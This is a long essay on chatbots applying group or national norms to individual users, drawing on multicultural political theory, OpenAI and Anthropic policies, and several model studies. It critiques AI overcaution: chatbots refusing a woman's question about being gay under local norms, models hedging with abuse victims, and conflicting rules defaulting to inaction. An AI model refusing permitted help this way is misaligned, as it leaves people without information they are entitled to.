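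Kwame Anthony Appiah argued in *The Ethics of Identity* (2005) that labels come with scripts for how the people they describe should behave. A state that recognises an identity may also harden it, an effect he called the Medusa syndrome after the monster whose gaze turned people to stone. Chatbots could have the same effect if they gave everyone in a country answers based on its present majority view. In South Africa, a restrictive chatbot profile fixed in 2013 might have slowed the later fall in disapproval of homosexuality.

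Sen's view can sound too light-hearted about attachments people feel they didn't choose. Parekh thinks membership in a culture shapes someone's personality and the values she deliberates with, which a taste in music rarely does. But people who share even a deep attachment may disagree about what it requires. Kukathas points out that after 1680 the Pueblo Indians didn't unite again until 1920, when they opposed a bill that threatened their land. Several of their languages were mutually unintelligible, and they differed in ceremonies and political organization. In most of those years, there was no single Pueblo view for an outsider to consult.

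Narrower categories don't fully answer Sen either. Even if the 11 traits that Zhu and colleagues used had predicted people's answers well, the system, rather than the person, would have decided which of her affiliations mattered for the question.

### Kymlicka and Kukathas on a group's power over its members

Political philosophers have argued for decades about how much power a group should have over members who disagree with it. In *Multicultural Citizenship* (1995), Kymlicka distinguishes two kinds of claims a group can make. An external protection shields the group from decisions by the larger society, as land and language rights do. An internal restriction limits the liberty of the group's own members, for example by stopping them from questioning its practices. Kymlicka supports external protections that make groups more equal but rejects internal restrictions in all but extreme circumstances.

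By this test, the refusal the woman received looks like an internal restriction, because it limits a member who wants to question a local attitude. Even so, Kymlicka thinks liberals may impose their principles on national minorities or foreign countries only in cases of gross abuse, such as slavery or genocide. Kukathas finds this position unstable, since condemning a restriction without acting against it has little practical effect.

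His criticism applies less strongly to a chatbot developer. A state that objects to a minority's rule must either override or tolerate it, whereas a developer has to decide whether it will enforce the rule itself. It can answer the woman without compelling anyone in her country to do anything. Refusing her would enforce the restriction on the group's behalf, which a policy of non-intervention doesn't require.

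Halley, in *Culture Constrains*, doubts that Kymlicka's two categories can be separated. A rule that protects a tribe may also reward a member for marrying inside it and penalise her for marrying outside. Suppose an Indigenous community asks chatbot companies not to retell its sacred stories. The request protects the community from tourists, but it also restricts a young member who wants to hear a story her elders keep from her. A chatbot instructed not to tell the stories would refuse both her and a tourist.

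Kukathas (2003), in *The liberal archipelago*, starts from freedom of association and pictures a free society as a sea of islands, each with its own rules, between which people may move. The islands don't have to be liberal. In a passage that Fagan quotes, Kukathas calls the right to leave "the individual's only fundamental right". Norton (2021), in *Illiberal groups in a liberal society*, observes that most liberals would call that right necessary, but Kukathas is unusual in thinking it sufficient. Kukathas admits that this leaves many vulnerable people, particularly children, at the mercy of their groups, and Susan Moller Okin, Ayelet Shachar and Leslie Green have argued on behalf of such members.

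The value of the right to leave depends on what a person knows and can do. Kukathas imagines Fatima, a village wife and mother who accepts her life. He considers her free because nobody would stop her from leaving, even if she doesn't know she could. Baccarini and Perhat respond with the example of Meliha, who hates her life in a closed community but doesn't know of any other. In a second version, she does know, but the journey would probably kill her, and her upbringing has left her unable to cope outside. They conclude that a real freedom to leave requires information and the ability to live decently elsewhere.

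Kukathas could reply that every choice means giving something up, and that an employer who raises someone's wages does nothing wrong, even though she then has more to lose by resigning. Baccarini and Perhat accept this but think Meliha's case is different, because her community's own practices made all her alternatives miserable.

Neither Kymlicka nor Kukathas was writing about chatbots, but their principles suggest the following verdicts.

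| Case | Kymlicka | Kukathas |
|---|---|---|
| A general chatbot refuses the woman under a local norm, but another would answer | Objectionable, because the norm limits a member's freedom to question local attitudes | Acceptable, because she can go elsewhere |
| The state also blocks every other chatbot | More seriously objectionable | Doubtful, because she can escape the norm only by emigrating |
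| Her church's own chatbot refuses, but others would answer | Acceptable, if she uses it by choice | Acceptable |
| A minority asks companies not to retell its sacred stories to outsiders | Possibly justified as an external protection | The minority has no special right to this, though companies may agree |

Kukathas and Kymlicka disagree most clearly over the first case. For Kukathas, the availability of another chatbot settles the matter, while for Kymlicka it only makes a bad norm easier to bear. In the last case, Kymlicka is more willing than Kukathas to support the group.

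The woman could also lose her alternatives without any ban. Crooked Timber's *Thinking About Groups* (2017) describes how private associations can build an order resembling apartheid by ostracizing people, with every member exercising ordinary freedom of association. Chatbot companies could produce a milder version of this if each decided, out of caution, to apply the local norm. She would then have nobody to answer her question, even though the companies had followed Kukathas's rules.

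### How far an assigned group resembles a community

These theories assume that a group's members share some part of their lives, but an assigned group may exist only as a row in a database.

Kukathas thinks groups are strong to the extent that their members recognise the authority of leaders or institutions. A churchgoer who follows a strict rule has recognised the church's authority, but people whose internet addresses point to Kazakhstan haven't recognised any authority by connecting, and many won't know that a chatbot treats them as a group. Nobody consents to being born in a country either, and Kukathas lists children among a community's involuntary members. But people born into a community usually get something from it, such as a language, relatives and neighbours, which being assigned to a group doesn't in itself provide.

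Its members also have no say in its norms. Kymlicka notes that people who demand human rights within their group often want a part in interpreting its traditions. The woman can argue with her neighbours, and may even persuade half her town, but the group profile will stay the same until somebody collects new data. The Swede whose employer routes his traffic through her country isn't even a member of the group. The woman does belong to the country, but that doesn't make her a member of the part of it that holds the norm.

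The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Freedom of Association* focuses on the rights to exclude people, to leave, and to run an organization autonomously. Only the right to leave has a clear counterpart in an assigned group. Such a group can't exclude anyone, because software assigns its members, and it has no organization to run.

That right should be easier to grant here than in the cases philosophers usually discuss. *Between Intra-Group Vulnerability and Inter-Group Vulnerability* (2022) traces the idea of exit to a free-market model, and objects that making people choose between submitting and leaving can cause them more financial and emotional distress. Meliha would have to give up everyone she knows. The woman would keep her family, her language and her country if a chatbot stopped applying its profile to her, and as a chatbot user she is something like a customer. But switching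 chatbots won't help her if they all look up the same location. And if a system assigns her to a group without disclosing it, she is like the first Meliha, who stays because she doesn't know she could go anywhere else.

Some assigned groups coincide with real communities. Members of a church may have joined knowing its rules, and an elected tribal council may have debated a request to chatbot companies before making it. In such cases, the arguments for self-government keep some of their usual force. A developer who relies on these arguments should be able to name the body that adopted the norm and explain how a member who disagrees could try to change it.

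## Vulnerable members and the protections no group profile may remove

Vulnerable members are people who face a higher than usual risk of harm, either from their group's norms or from the absence of those norms. A churchgoer who dislikes a rule can argue for changing it at the next meeting, but a wife whose husband reads her messages may be unable to wait for the meeting or attend it. People in her position are the main reason to want minimum protections, which are owed to every user and which no group profile, operator or government version may remove.

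### Members harmed by a norm and members protected by one

The woman who asked about being gay is vulnerable because of her group's norm. So is a man in a country that punishes apostasy who has lost his faith and wants to know how others told their families. Norms about marriage can be even more dangerous. *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia, 2025) cites World Values Survey results in which 91% of New Zealanders said that a man is never justified in beating his wife. In Tajikistan only 23% said so, and most people chose an answer between "never" and "always". If a developer calibrated a model to Tajik opinion, as distributional pluralism requires, the model would usually tell a beaten wife who asked whether she had deserved it that the answer depends on the circumstances.

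Strict norms protect other members of the group. In 2023 the US National Eating Disorders Association withdrew its chatbot, Tessa, after users reported that it had recommended cutting calories and regular weighing. Doctors often give that advice to overweight patients, but it could set back someone recovering from anorexia. A platform for people in recovery has good reason to rule out calorie targets, even though some members will ask for them. Minors are the other obvious case. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* sets out separate principles for users aged 13 to 17 that give priority to prevention and early intervention.

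A system has to consider how each norm affects a vulnerable user, rather than become stricter with that user about everything. A norm against discussing homosexuality harms a gay fifteen-year-old, while a norm against helping him arrange to meet an adult stranger protects him. A stricter setting across the board would keep the protection but deny him the information, and a looser one would give him the information but remove the protection.

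The two kinds of norm can also look alike to the people who enforce them. A clinic may believe that a patient's illness distorts her judgment about food and that she will be grateful later. The gay woman's parents may likewise believe that her judgment is distorted and that she will thank them. The source of the harm distinguishes the two cases, even if the clinic and the parents are equally sincere. Starvation damages the heart regardless of what anyone thinks of it, whereas much of the harm that gay people suffer comes from how others treat them, and a refusal adds to that harm.

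An adult with anorexia is still a hard case, because she is competent in most respects and the restriction concerns her own body. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes a milder version of the problem in OpenAI's Model Spec of October 2026. A user has asked ChatGPT to stop him ordering sweets on impulse, and later asks for a chocolate lava cake. Under the Spec, the model should ask him one question, then place the order if he confirms. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, objects that people should be able to bind themselves more tightly than this. One question is probably enough for a cake order, but if a woman with anorexia ruled out calorie targets while she was well, a confirmation she can give in two seconds will protect her very little during a relapse.

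### Okin, Shachar and Green on minorities within minorities

In *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?* (1997), the political theorist Susan Moller Okin argued that defenders of group rights had paid attention to differences between groups and neglected differences of power inside them. Many cultural rules concern marriage, sex, children and inheritance, and these rules weigh more heavily on women, who spend more of their lives on family and household matters. The people who speak for a group are mostly its older men. A right granted to "the culture" therefore tends to strengthen men's control over women, much of it at home, where outsiders don't see it.

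Okin's main example was France's quiet policy in the 1980s of letting immigrant men bring several wives into the country. The wives eventually told reporters that polygamy was barely tolerable in their countries of origin and unbearable in crowded French flats. The government could have learned this earlier by asking them. Okin concluded that women must be fully represented in any negotiation over group rights, especially young women, because older women often help to enforce the group's rules.

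Her argument counts against taking a group profile from community leaders, but it also shows a weakness in profiles based on members' own ratings. Even if half the raters are women, the wives harmed by a norm may be a small minority. A majority vote would then go against them, though they know most about the norm's effects.

The legal scholar Azizah al-Hibri replied that Okin judged other cultures from outside and overlooked women who oppose patriarchal readings from within their own religion. Her point applies when a chatbot answers a woman whose husband beats her. The woman may want to know what scholars of her own faith have written against violence in marriage, and an answer that treats her religion as the problem could be useless to her. The chatbot can give her those scholars' arguments along with the phone number of a shelter.

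Ayelet Shachar's *Multicultural Jurisdictions* (2001) concerns what happens when a state gives a group legal authority, especially over family law. A policy meant to reduce inequality between groups can leave some members more exposed to mistreatment within their own group, which Shachar calls "the paradox of multicultural vulnerability." One of her cases is *Santa Clara Pueblo v. Martinez*. Julia Martinez, a member of the Pueblo, married a Navajo man. The tribe granted membership to the children of men who married outsiders, but not to the children of women who did, so her children could not vote in tribal elections and had no right to remain in the family home after her death. In 1978 the US Supreme Court declined to intervene, largely out of respect for tribal self-government.

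A chatbot company that adopts a national norm out of respect is in a similar position to the state in Shachar's argument. Before the company adopted the norm, the gay woman had to deal with her neighbours' opinions but could read what she liked in private. Afterwards, a foreign company applied the norm to her private reading too.

Shachar proposed splitting authority between the group and the state. A religious community might decide whom it considers married, while the state decides who gets the house and the children. A member whom one authority failed could turn to the other at agreed points. Because each could lose her to the other, both would have a reason to treat her better. Under this approach, a church could decide how its chatbot explains the church's teaching on divorce, but could not stop the chatbot from giving a beaten wife the number of a shelter.

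Such matters don't always stay separate. A husband who controls whether his wife can get a religious divorce can demand the house in exchange for his consent, and an explanation of a church's teaching on divorce can frighten someone out of calling a shelter. Shachar's scheme also requires the member to know where else she can turn, so it works better if the chatbot tells her.

Leslie Green's essay *Internal Minorities and Their Rights* (1994) points out that a minority can oppress people because it contains minorities weaker than itself. A gay member of a religious minority may face hostility from the wider society because of his religion and from his religious group because of his sexuality. Green warned that without respect for such internal minorities, a liberal society risks becoming "a mosaic of tyrannies". He argued that the reasons for protecting the group from the majority also support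 protecting the member from the group, so a leader who relies on those reasons against the state can't consistently reject them when a member relies on them against the group.

Green's argument doesn't depend on valuing autonomy, which helps against critics who call autonomy a Western preoccupation. But it leaves open how much an internal minority may demand. The woman could ask that her country's profile represent gay people's views in proportion to their numbers, or only that it not stop her from getting an answer. The second demand is more modest and would help her more, since a proportional profile would still mostly reflect the majority.

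All three wrote mainly about members harmed by their group's norms. They offer less guidance on a recovery platform that refuses calorie targets, where people may have joined because of the strict norm. Exempting a member from that norm could itself injure her.

### Why a single standard can fail the same people

A developer worried about group profiles might drop them and give everybody the same careful answer, but this can fail the people who most need help. *Recognition Without Authorization* (Van Nuenen, 2026) compared advice from four inexpensive models with the top-voted comments on 11,565 posts in a Reddit forum about relationships. In one post, a woman wrote that her husband monitored her phone, criticised her friendships and had started timing her trips to the grocery store. The top comment called this controlling behaviour and told her to start making an exit plan. GPT-4.1-nano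 called it "a really challenging dynamic" and suggested an open conversation about boundaries, and perhaps couples counselling.

Van Nuenen used word lists to measure how far the advice favoured leaving over staying. He also picked out 153 posts, many of them about abuse, infidelity or threats, on which at least 70% of the qualifying comments used the language of leaving. The last two columns of the table show each model's figure divided by the forum's.

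| Source of advice | Leave ratio, all posts | Leave ratio, 153 posts | Share of forum's figure, all posts | Share of forum's figure, 153 posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top comment | 0.58 | 0.87 | | |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 69% | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.37 | 0.57 | 64% | 66% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.22 | 0.37 | 38% | 43% |
| Ministral 8B | 0.20 | 0.34 | 34% | 39% |

Van Nuenen stresses that the gap between the models and the forum is widest where the forum is most certain. The average gap does grow in absolute terms, from 0.28 to 0.41. But he selected these posts because their comments used the language of leaving, which in itself raises the forum's figure. Relative to that figure, the gap shrank slightly for three of the four models. So the models did respond to more serious situations, but they started from a much lower level than the forum.

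Stronger evidence comes from 891 posts that all four models, in a separate task, had classified as involving some kind of harm. The models' leave ratio on these posts was 0.39, compared with 0.64 for the forum. The models' ratio was 0.28 on posts where none of them had identified harm, so their advice changed only modestly when they had identified it.

The forum isn't a standard of good advice either, and van Nuenen doesn't treat it as one. Its commenters assume that the person has money and somewhere to go. They agree most on posts that fit a familiar story, such as controlling behaviour, which accounts for 28% of the high-consensus posts but only 8% of all posts. "Leave" can also be dangerous advice on its own. Campbell and colleagues found in *Risk Factors for Femicide in Abusive Relationships* (2003) that women who had separated from a highly controlling partner were at much greater risk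 of being killed. The woman with the timed shopping trips needs a plan for leaving safely, and neither "leave" nor a suggestion of couples counselling gives her one.

Asking a model to adopt the community's norms only partly helped. In a test on 500 posts, van Nuenen told the models to respond as a commenter on the forum would. The gap in advice to leave shrank by 38%, but the gap in giving people permission to act, rather than reassuring them, grew by 77%. DeepSeek took on the forum's directness, while GPT-4.1-nano kept hedging. Group-level routing could therefore reproduce a community's tone without the part of its advice that a vulnerable member needs. All four models are low-cost, so stronger ones may do better.

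Other researchers have tested whether an answer is safe for the particular person who receives it. For *Personalized Safety in LLMs* (2025), Wu and colleagues built 14,000 scenarios in seven sensitive domains, in versions with and without the user's background. Across six models, safety scores rose by 43.2% when the models received the background. *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (In et al., 2025) examines cases where a model knows something about a user that makes an ordinary request dangerous, such as a request for a cocktail recipe from someone who has said that he is an alcoholic. In its tests, widely used models often failed to take such facts into account, though prompting them to reason through the user's situation first helped.

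These benchmarks support adapting answers to individuals but give little support for adapting them to groups, because the useful facts were about the person. A user's country is a very poor guide to whether she is depressed or has a violent husband. Wu and colleagues also designed a method that chooses which facts to ask for. It asked users an average of 2.7 questions and raised safety scores by up to 31.6%.

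The scenarios are artificial, so a higher score doesn't establish that fewer people would be harmed. A model that knows more about a user can also treat her worse, as Claude Opus did in 2024 when it condescended to people with little education. Personal questions carry another risk for the gay woman, because her answers may be stored where somebody else can read them.

### Country versions of ChatGPT

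The companies that build AI models decide which protections a country's norms can remove. OpenAI published its localization policy on 6 February 2026, the same day Albergotti reported that the company was working with G42, an Abu Dhabi AI conglomerate, on a version of ChatGPT for the United Arab Emirates.

People familiar with the project said this version would suit the country's dialect, political outlook and speech restrictions. One person who had worked on it said the UAE hoped it would follow a political line consistent with the monarchy's. G42's chairman is the president's brother and the government's national security adviser. OpenAI officials told Albergotti that the version was for the government's own use and the global ChatGPT would remain available to everyone else, with notices where Emirati law prohibits content. Details were still under discussion in February.

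One of OpenAI's two sets of commitments, the "red-line principles", applies to every deployment, including those built with governments. OpenAI promises not to let its models enable severe harms such as violence, persecution or mass surveillance. It also promises not to allow their use for targeted or large-scale exclusion, for manipulation, or for undermining human autonomy or participation in civic life, and to safeguard users' privacy.

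The second set applies only to products OpenAI offers directly to consumers, such as ordinary ChatGPT. It includes the promises about balanced facts and labelled omissions, and adds that people should have easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information. When content is omitted for legal reasons, the label must explain the omission "without disclosing the redacted content itself".

If the gay woman uses the ordinary ChatGPT and OpenAI decides that her country's law covers her question, she gets a notice that the answer omits information about homosexuality because of the law. The answer doesn't tell her how people come to know that they are gay or give her the address of a support group.

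From the notice, she learns what she wouldn't from a silent omission: that an answer exists, and that she didn't get it because of the law, not a fault in her question. But a notice helps mainly people who can look elsewhere, and a country that restricts a chatbot may restrict other sources too, as Kazakhstan does with LGBTQ news.

How much OpenAI leaves out probably matters more to her than how well it labels the omission. The policy calls for a notice about omitted content, so it doesn't require ChatGPT to reject the whole question. If the law bans only public promotion, then, read carefully, it might not require ChatGPT to omit anything from a private conversation.

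She may also have a claim under the promise of safety-critical information. If she adds that her brothers have threatened her, a shelter's phone number is plainly safety-critical, even if the shelter serves gay people. The Model Spec of October 2025 includes an exception for legal compliance in its rule that localization can't override higher principles, but not in its promise of safety-critical information. On a natural reading, then, she should get the number. OpenAI doesn't define "safety-critical" in either text, though, and a cautious lawyer could read it more narrowly.

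Another rule in that version works against her. "Root" rules rank above all other instructions, and nobody can override them. When two of them conflict, the model "should default to inaction". That is sensible if a user might be building a weapon. But root rules also require models to avoid violating laws, so if a legal ban collided with another root rule that favoured helping her, the model would do nothing by default, which is the harmful option for someone who needs somewhere to sleep tonight.

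Her position is weaker if she uses a service built on a government version. OpenAI encourages but doesn't require outside developers and organizations to follow the consumer principles. If a ministry built a public help service on the UAE model, persecution and mass surveillance would still be off limits, but OpenAI's published commitments wouldn't entitle her to a notice. A notice might also be hard to provide. A filter can record the passages it deletes, but additional training that favours one political line changes the whole answer and leaves no deleted passage to report. Whether such training counts as "manipulation" under the red lines is debatable, and OpenAI gives no test for deciding.

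OpenAI has revised the Model Spec several times since October 2025. The 18 August 2026 version clarified how models should treat teenagers, and the current version dates from 29 October 2026. thezvi compared the current version with the previous one and found the red-line principles unchanged and the order of authority essentially the same. The explanation of root rules now puts more emphasis on private information and applicable laws, which, if anything, strengthens the legal restriction in her case.

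Other changes help her by limiting implicit personalization, in which a model adapts its answers to traits it has inferred. In one example in the new version, a user who has called himself a committed Democrat asks about a Supreme Court decision, and the model should give him both sides unless he asks for a partisan account. According to Clubic, OpenAI writes that users should never have to wonder whether they would have got a better answer without personalization. A model would seem to breach this standard if it softened its answer because it guessed that the woman came from a religious family, but not if it refused because the law required it to.

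Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that the revision also adds principles for following relevant social norms. Their effect on a dissenting member depends largely on which society's norms count as relevant and whether they apply in private. OpenAI concedes that its current models do not yet fully reflect the document, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

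### What OpenAI and Anthropic promise every user

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, lets operators restrict what the model helps with but not turn it against its users. Whatever an operator's instructions, Claude should tell users what it can't help with, even if it doesn't explain why, so they can look for help elsewhere. When somebody's life is at risk, it should direct the user to emergency services or give basic safety guidance, as Storyboard18's *Anthropic updates Claude’s ‘Constitution’ with sharper focus on ethics and safety* reports.

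For the woman, each company's approach fills a gap in the other's. OpenAI promises to explain omissions made for legal reasons, but only in its own consumer products. Anthropic's promise also applies when another company runs the chatbot, but that operator can withhold the reason. Without the reason, she can't tell whether the omission reflects a law or a company's preference, which call for different responses. A combined minimum would require every product to tell her that something is missing and whether a law or the operator is responsible.

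Their emergency provisions may also cover different situations. "Safety-critical information" could include how to avoid blackmail on a dating site or which clinics keep records private. A risk to life is a higher threshold, which the brothers' threats would meet but the ordinary loneliness behind her original question probably would not.

Anthropic also wants Claude to refuse to help operators discriminate illegally against users on the basis of protected characteristics. If local law determines what is illegal, this would protect a gay user in much of Europe. But a country that criminalises homosexuality is unlikely to ban discrimination against gay people, so a gay user there would probably lack this protection, even though she needs it more.

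Most of the rules that nobody can override protect people other than the user. Claude's hard constraints include never giving meaningful help with a bioweapons attack, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the company's own hard rules as mostly prohibitive. A model can always comply with a prohibition by refusing. But a dissenting or endangered user usually needs the model to have a positive duty, such as explaining an omission or giving a phone number, which it would breach by refusing. Positive duties are also harder to make absolute, because a developer has to specify how much help is enough.

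Prohibitions work better for users whom a strict norm protects. Under OpenAI's rule, localization can neither loosen nor tighten the higher-level safeguards except to comply with the law. If most people in a country saw nothing wrong with extreme dieting, that alone would not allow ChatGPT to abandon a higher-level safeguard for people with eating disorders.

These protections describe what the companies intend. Anthropic's *Claude's constitution* acknowledges that Claude's behaviour may not always match its ideals, and OpenAI says much the same about its models. A user who gets less than the minimum can cite the published promise to support a complaint, but that doesn't provide the missing answer.

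### Human rights and the charge of parochialism

Companies often turn to human rights when they need a standard above local norms. OpenAI calls human safety and human rights "paramount" to its mission. Anthropic's first constitution for Claude, from 2023, drew on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service, according to Fortune.

The Declaration gives the woman a fairly direct claim, because Article 19 includes the freedom to seek and receive information through any media. The later treaty on civil and political rights allows states to limit that freedom by law, including to protect public morals, and a government with a "propaganda" law will rely on this. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the treaty, considered such a law in *Fedotova v. Russian Federation* (2012). A Russian court had fined Irina Fedotova for displaying posters near a school, one of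 which described homosexuality as normal. The committee found a violation because Russia had not shown reasonable and objective criteria for restricting "propaganda of homosexuality" in particular. An adult who asks a question in private has an even stronger claim to protection than someone who displays posters near a school.

The treaty binds states, not companies. Under the UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights (2011), a company facing a national law that conflicts with human rights should obey the law but look for ways to honour those rights as far as it can. For a chatbot company, that could mean reading a vague ban narrowly, labelling what its chatbot omits and telling users about any danger.

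Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia looked for a tension between human rights and cultural diversity in models. They had five models answer World Values Survey questions and compared the answers with those of people in Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic ("WEIRD") countries. The GPT models' answers were closest to those of people in these countries, and BLOOM's and Qwen's were furthest. An answer counted as a violation if at least two of three judging models found that it violated an article of a human rights document. One such answer was agreeing that "a man who cannot father children is not a real man."

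| Model | Universal Declaration | ASEAN declaration | Arab charter | African charter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 11.9% | 13.5% | 10.8% | 13.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 13.9% | 16.7% | 13.0% | 15.3% |
| Qwen | 14.0% | 13.7% | 15.4% | 15.6% |
| Llama-3 | 14.7% | 15.8% | 16.4% | 16.2% |
| BLOOM | 15.6% | 14.2% | 12.3% | 15.2% |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that less WEIRD models were 2% to 4% more likely to violate human rights. Their figures support this for BLOOM under the Universal Declaration, but hardly for Qwen, which did about as well as GPT-3.5 and better than Llama-3. BLOOM had fewer violations than GPT-3.5 under all three regional documents. The differences may also come from very few answers. The percentages mostly move in steps of just under 0.3 points, which suggests about 350 answers per model, so BLOOM would have had about six more violations than GPT-3.5 under the Universal Declaration.

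Some of the judgments are disputable. Two of the researchers checked 150 answers by hand and agreed on 88% of them. They disagreed, for instance, about whether not wanting drug addicts as neighbours violates anyone's rights or is a personal preference. The models are old, and their survey answers may not predict how they would advise a user. The study does show that making a model more culturally varied doesn't by itself protect women or minorities. GPT-4's low figures under every document also suggest that a model can do comparatively well by both regional and universal standards.

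A more basic objection is that human rights are just another group's norms. During drafting in 1947, the American Anthropological Association's board warned that the Declaration might express only the values of Western Europe and America. The General Assembly adopted it a year later with 48 votes in favour, none against and eight abstentions. Saudi Arabia abstained, partly over the right to change one's religion. Much of Africa and Asia was still under colonial rule and had no vote. A critic can say that a Californian company applying the Declaration in Nigeria has replaced one foreign standard with another.

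Part of the answer is that the membership changed. Most states have since ratified the treaty on civil and political rights, including Kazakhstan and Nigeria, and Africa, South-East Asia and the Arab world have their own rights documents. But a government's ratification doesn't show that its people agree, and the regional documents leave room for local values on exactly the matters in dispute. The Human Rights Committee tried to address this problem in its general comment on freedom of expression (2011), which holds that a limit based on morals must not derive exclusively from a single tradition, whether Western or local.

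A company could also ask for less agreement by requiring only a few basic protections. Nobody has to approve of homosexuality for a chatbot to tell users that something is missing, warn them of danger and help when a life is at risk. A conservative community has its own reasons to want these protections, since its members also use chatbots run by people who don't share their values. Green's argument from consistency applies here, because a group that wants protection from a foreign company's norms can hardly object when its own members want some protection from the group.

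But under a thin minimum, the woman gets a notice and, in an emergency, a phone number, but no answer to her question. To justify answering it against local opinion, a company has to rely on a fuller right to receive information, the one critics call parochial. OpenAI would rather not settle moral questions for society, but any company that decides how much to tell her is making a moral judgment, whichever standard it uses.

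## How a user can correct or refuse an assignment

A user can sometimes override a group profile without waiting for the company to change it. The woman who asked about being gay can tell the chatbot that she doesn't share the norm, change a setting, prove something about who she is, object formally, or switch to another language, region or product, though each option has a drawback.

| Override | What the user must know | What the user must reveal | Who can't use it |
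|---|---|---|---|
| Saying so in the conversation | What the system has assumed | The trait or opinion itself | People who can't safely write it down, or whose operator forbids the model to act on it |
| A setting | That it exists and what it controls | A preference, stored with the account | People whose product doesn't offer one |
| Proof of identity | Which fact led to the assignment | A face, a document or both | People without documents, and members who really belong to the group |
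| A formal objection | The law or the company's procedure | An account and usually reasons | People outside the law's reach, and anyone who needs an answer today |
| Moving | That the answer differs elsewhere | The same question, to another company | People with one language, one affordable product or a state that blocks the rest |

All five depend on the user knowing that an assignment exists. The woman learned of hers from a notice, but someone whose religion a model has guessed from a few messages gets no notice and may never think to object.

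### Saying so in the conversation

The easiest way for a user to override an assignment is to say something like "I live here, but I don't hold that view." This works only if the model gives the sentence more weight than the cues that led to the assignment. *Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) tested a simpler case, in which users said who they were and then talked about things stereotypically linked to a different identity.

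The study ran 14,000 simulated conversations on three small open models, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B. The users came from 13 groups defined by age, gender, race or socio-economic status. After an introduction, each user asked for six pieces of advice about food, drinks, hobbies or friends' jokes. In 7,500 of the conversations, the user stated one group and then mentioned only things typical of another, as when a man asked about clothing design.

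To find out which group a model had inferred, the researchers added the words "I think the gender of this user is" (or the race, age or status) and measured the surprisal of each group $g$ as the next word:

$$s(g) = -\log P(g \mid \text{conversation and added words}).$$

The group with the lowest surprisal is the one to which the model assigns the highest probability. The researchers also trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict the user's group from the model's internal activations. Finally, they questioned the models as the user might, both directly ("What is my race?") and indirectly, for example by requesting a story about the user's favourite hobby.

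The models assigned an identity even to users who said nothing about themselves. After six questions about stereotypically Asian things, the probe classified Gemma's user as Asian 98.8% of the time, compared with 7.4% after neutral questions. For Llama, the figures were 24.6% and zero. Yet when the user asked directly, no model named the stereotyped group more than 2% of the time, so users can't reliably find out what a chatbot has assumed about them by asking it.

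Stating a group helped, but did not always override stereotypes. When a user's stated group conflicted with their stereotyped interests, Gemma's probe favoured the stereotype for non-binary users, white users, and anyone with stereotypically Asian or Hispanic interests. In these cases, it chose the stereotyped group 56.4% to 74.2% of the time and the stated group 23.9% to 39.3% of the time. It classified white users with stereotypically Black interests as Black 58.7% of the time, but Black users with stereotypically white interests as white only 3.0% of the time. Llama kept most stated identities, though its probe classified women with stereotypically male interests as men 38.6% of the time.

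A probe shows what information a model's activations contain, but the model may not use that information. The answers changed less than the probe readings did. For gender, Gemma's indirect answers mentioned only the stereotyped group 7.8% to 26.3% of the time, 7.8 to 20.3 percentage points more than in neutral conversations. The users also stated their identity only once, at the start. A real user who got a story about the wrong gender could state their identity again, and that might well work better.

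Neplenbroek and colleagues then corrected the models from the inside. If $h$ is a model's activations at some layer and $w_g$ the probe's weights for the stated group, steering replaces $h$ with

$$h' = h + N w_g,$$

where $N$ sets the strength. The table shows how often the stated group had the lowest surprisal in some of the harder cases.

| Model | Stated group | Interests typical of | Before steering | After steering |
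|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | Non-binary | Women | 1.6% | 83.6% |
| Gemma | Hispanic | Asian people | 4.0% | 69.6% |
| Llama | Men | Women | 31.2% | 100% |
| Llama | Asian | Hispanic people | 16.4% | 100% |
| Llama | Non-binary | Men | 30.8% | 52.8% |

The researchers write that steering put the stated group first in more than 77% of conversations, but some of their results are lower, down to 52.8%. In its answers, Gemma mentioned a non-binary user's stated identity far more often after steering, while Llama mentioned it slightly less often. When $N$ was too high, Gemma's story about a man's hobby became a loop of the same few words.

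Steering could correct a model's assignment of a user to a group, but it could not remove the assignment. When the researchers steered towards "no information" for users who hadn't stated a group, the models often mentioned the stereotyped group more. After stereotypically Black topics, OLMo's rate rose from 32.5% to 43.8%. Col and Chan found something similar with location, where the word "Unknown" had its own effect on answers. These methods may not yet work for a user who would rather not belong to any group. She also can't steer a model herself, because that requires access to its internals.

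A dissenting member has a further problem. Her identity is not in dispute, so she has to say that she disagrees with her group's norms. In Borah and colleagues' experiment, models gave local people less leeway than foreigners who wanted the same thing, so saying "I'm from here, and I disagree" could work less well for her than falsely saying "I'm a visitor".

### Changing a setting

A setting lasts beyond one conversation and doesn't depend on how a model interprets a sentence. According to OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18*, an adult can turn on "Reduce sensitive content" in the safety settings and turn it off at any time. The user needs to know where the setting is but doesn't have to give a reason for changing it.

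However, a user can't specify much with one switch. OpenAI's examples of the content it reduces include gore, dangerous challenges, sexual roleplay and unhealthy dieting, but not gambling, so the Swede who wants no betting tips would probably have to write his own instruction.

ChatGPT's Age setting is useful even though the user can't edit it, because it shows him which group the system has assigned him to. The woman would benefit from a similar line stating which country's norms her chatbot applies.

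### Proving one's age to ChatGPT

ChatGPT's age prediction is the best-documented case of an assignment that users can appeal. OpenAI began the rollout on 20 January 2026. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), a model uses the account's age, the times of day it is active, usage patterns and the user's stated age to estimate whether the user is under 18. A later OpenAI help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adds the general topics the user discusses. If the system isn't confident in its estimate, it applies the stricter version.

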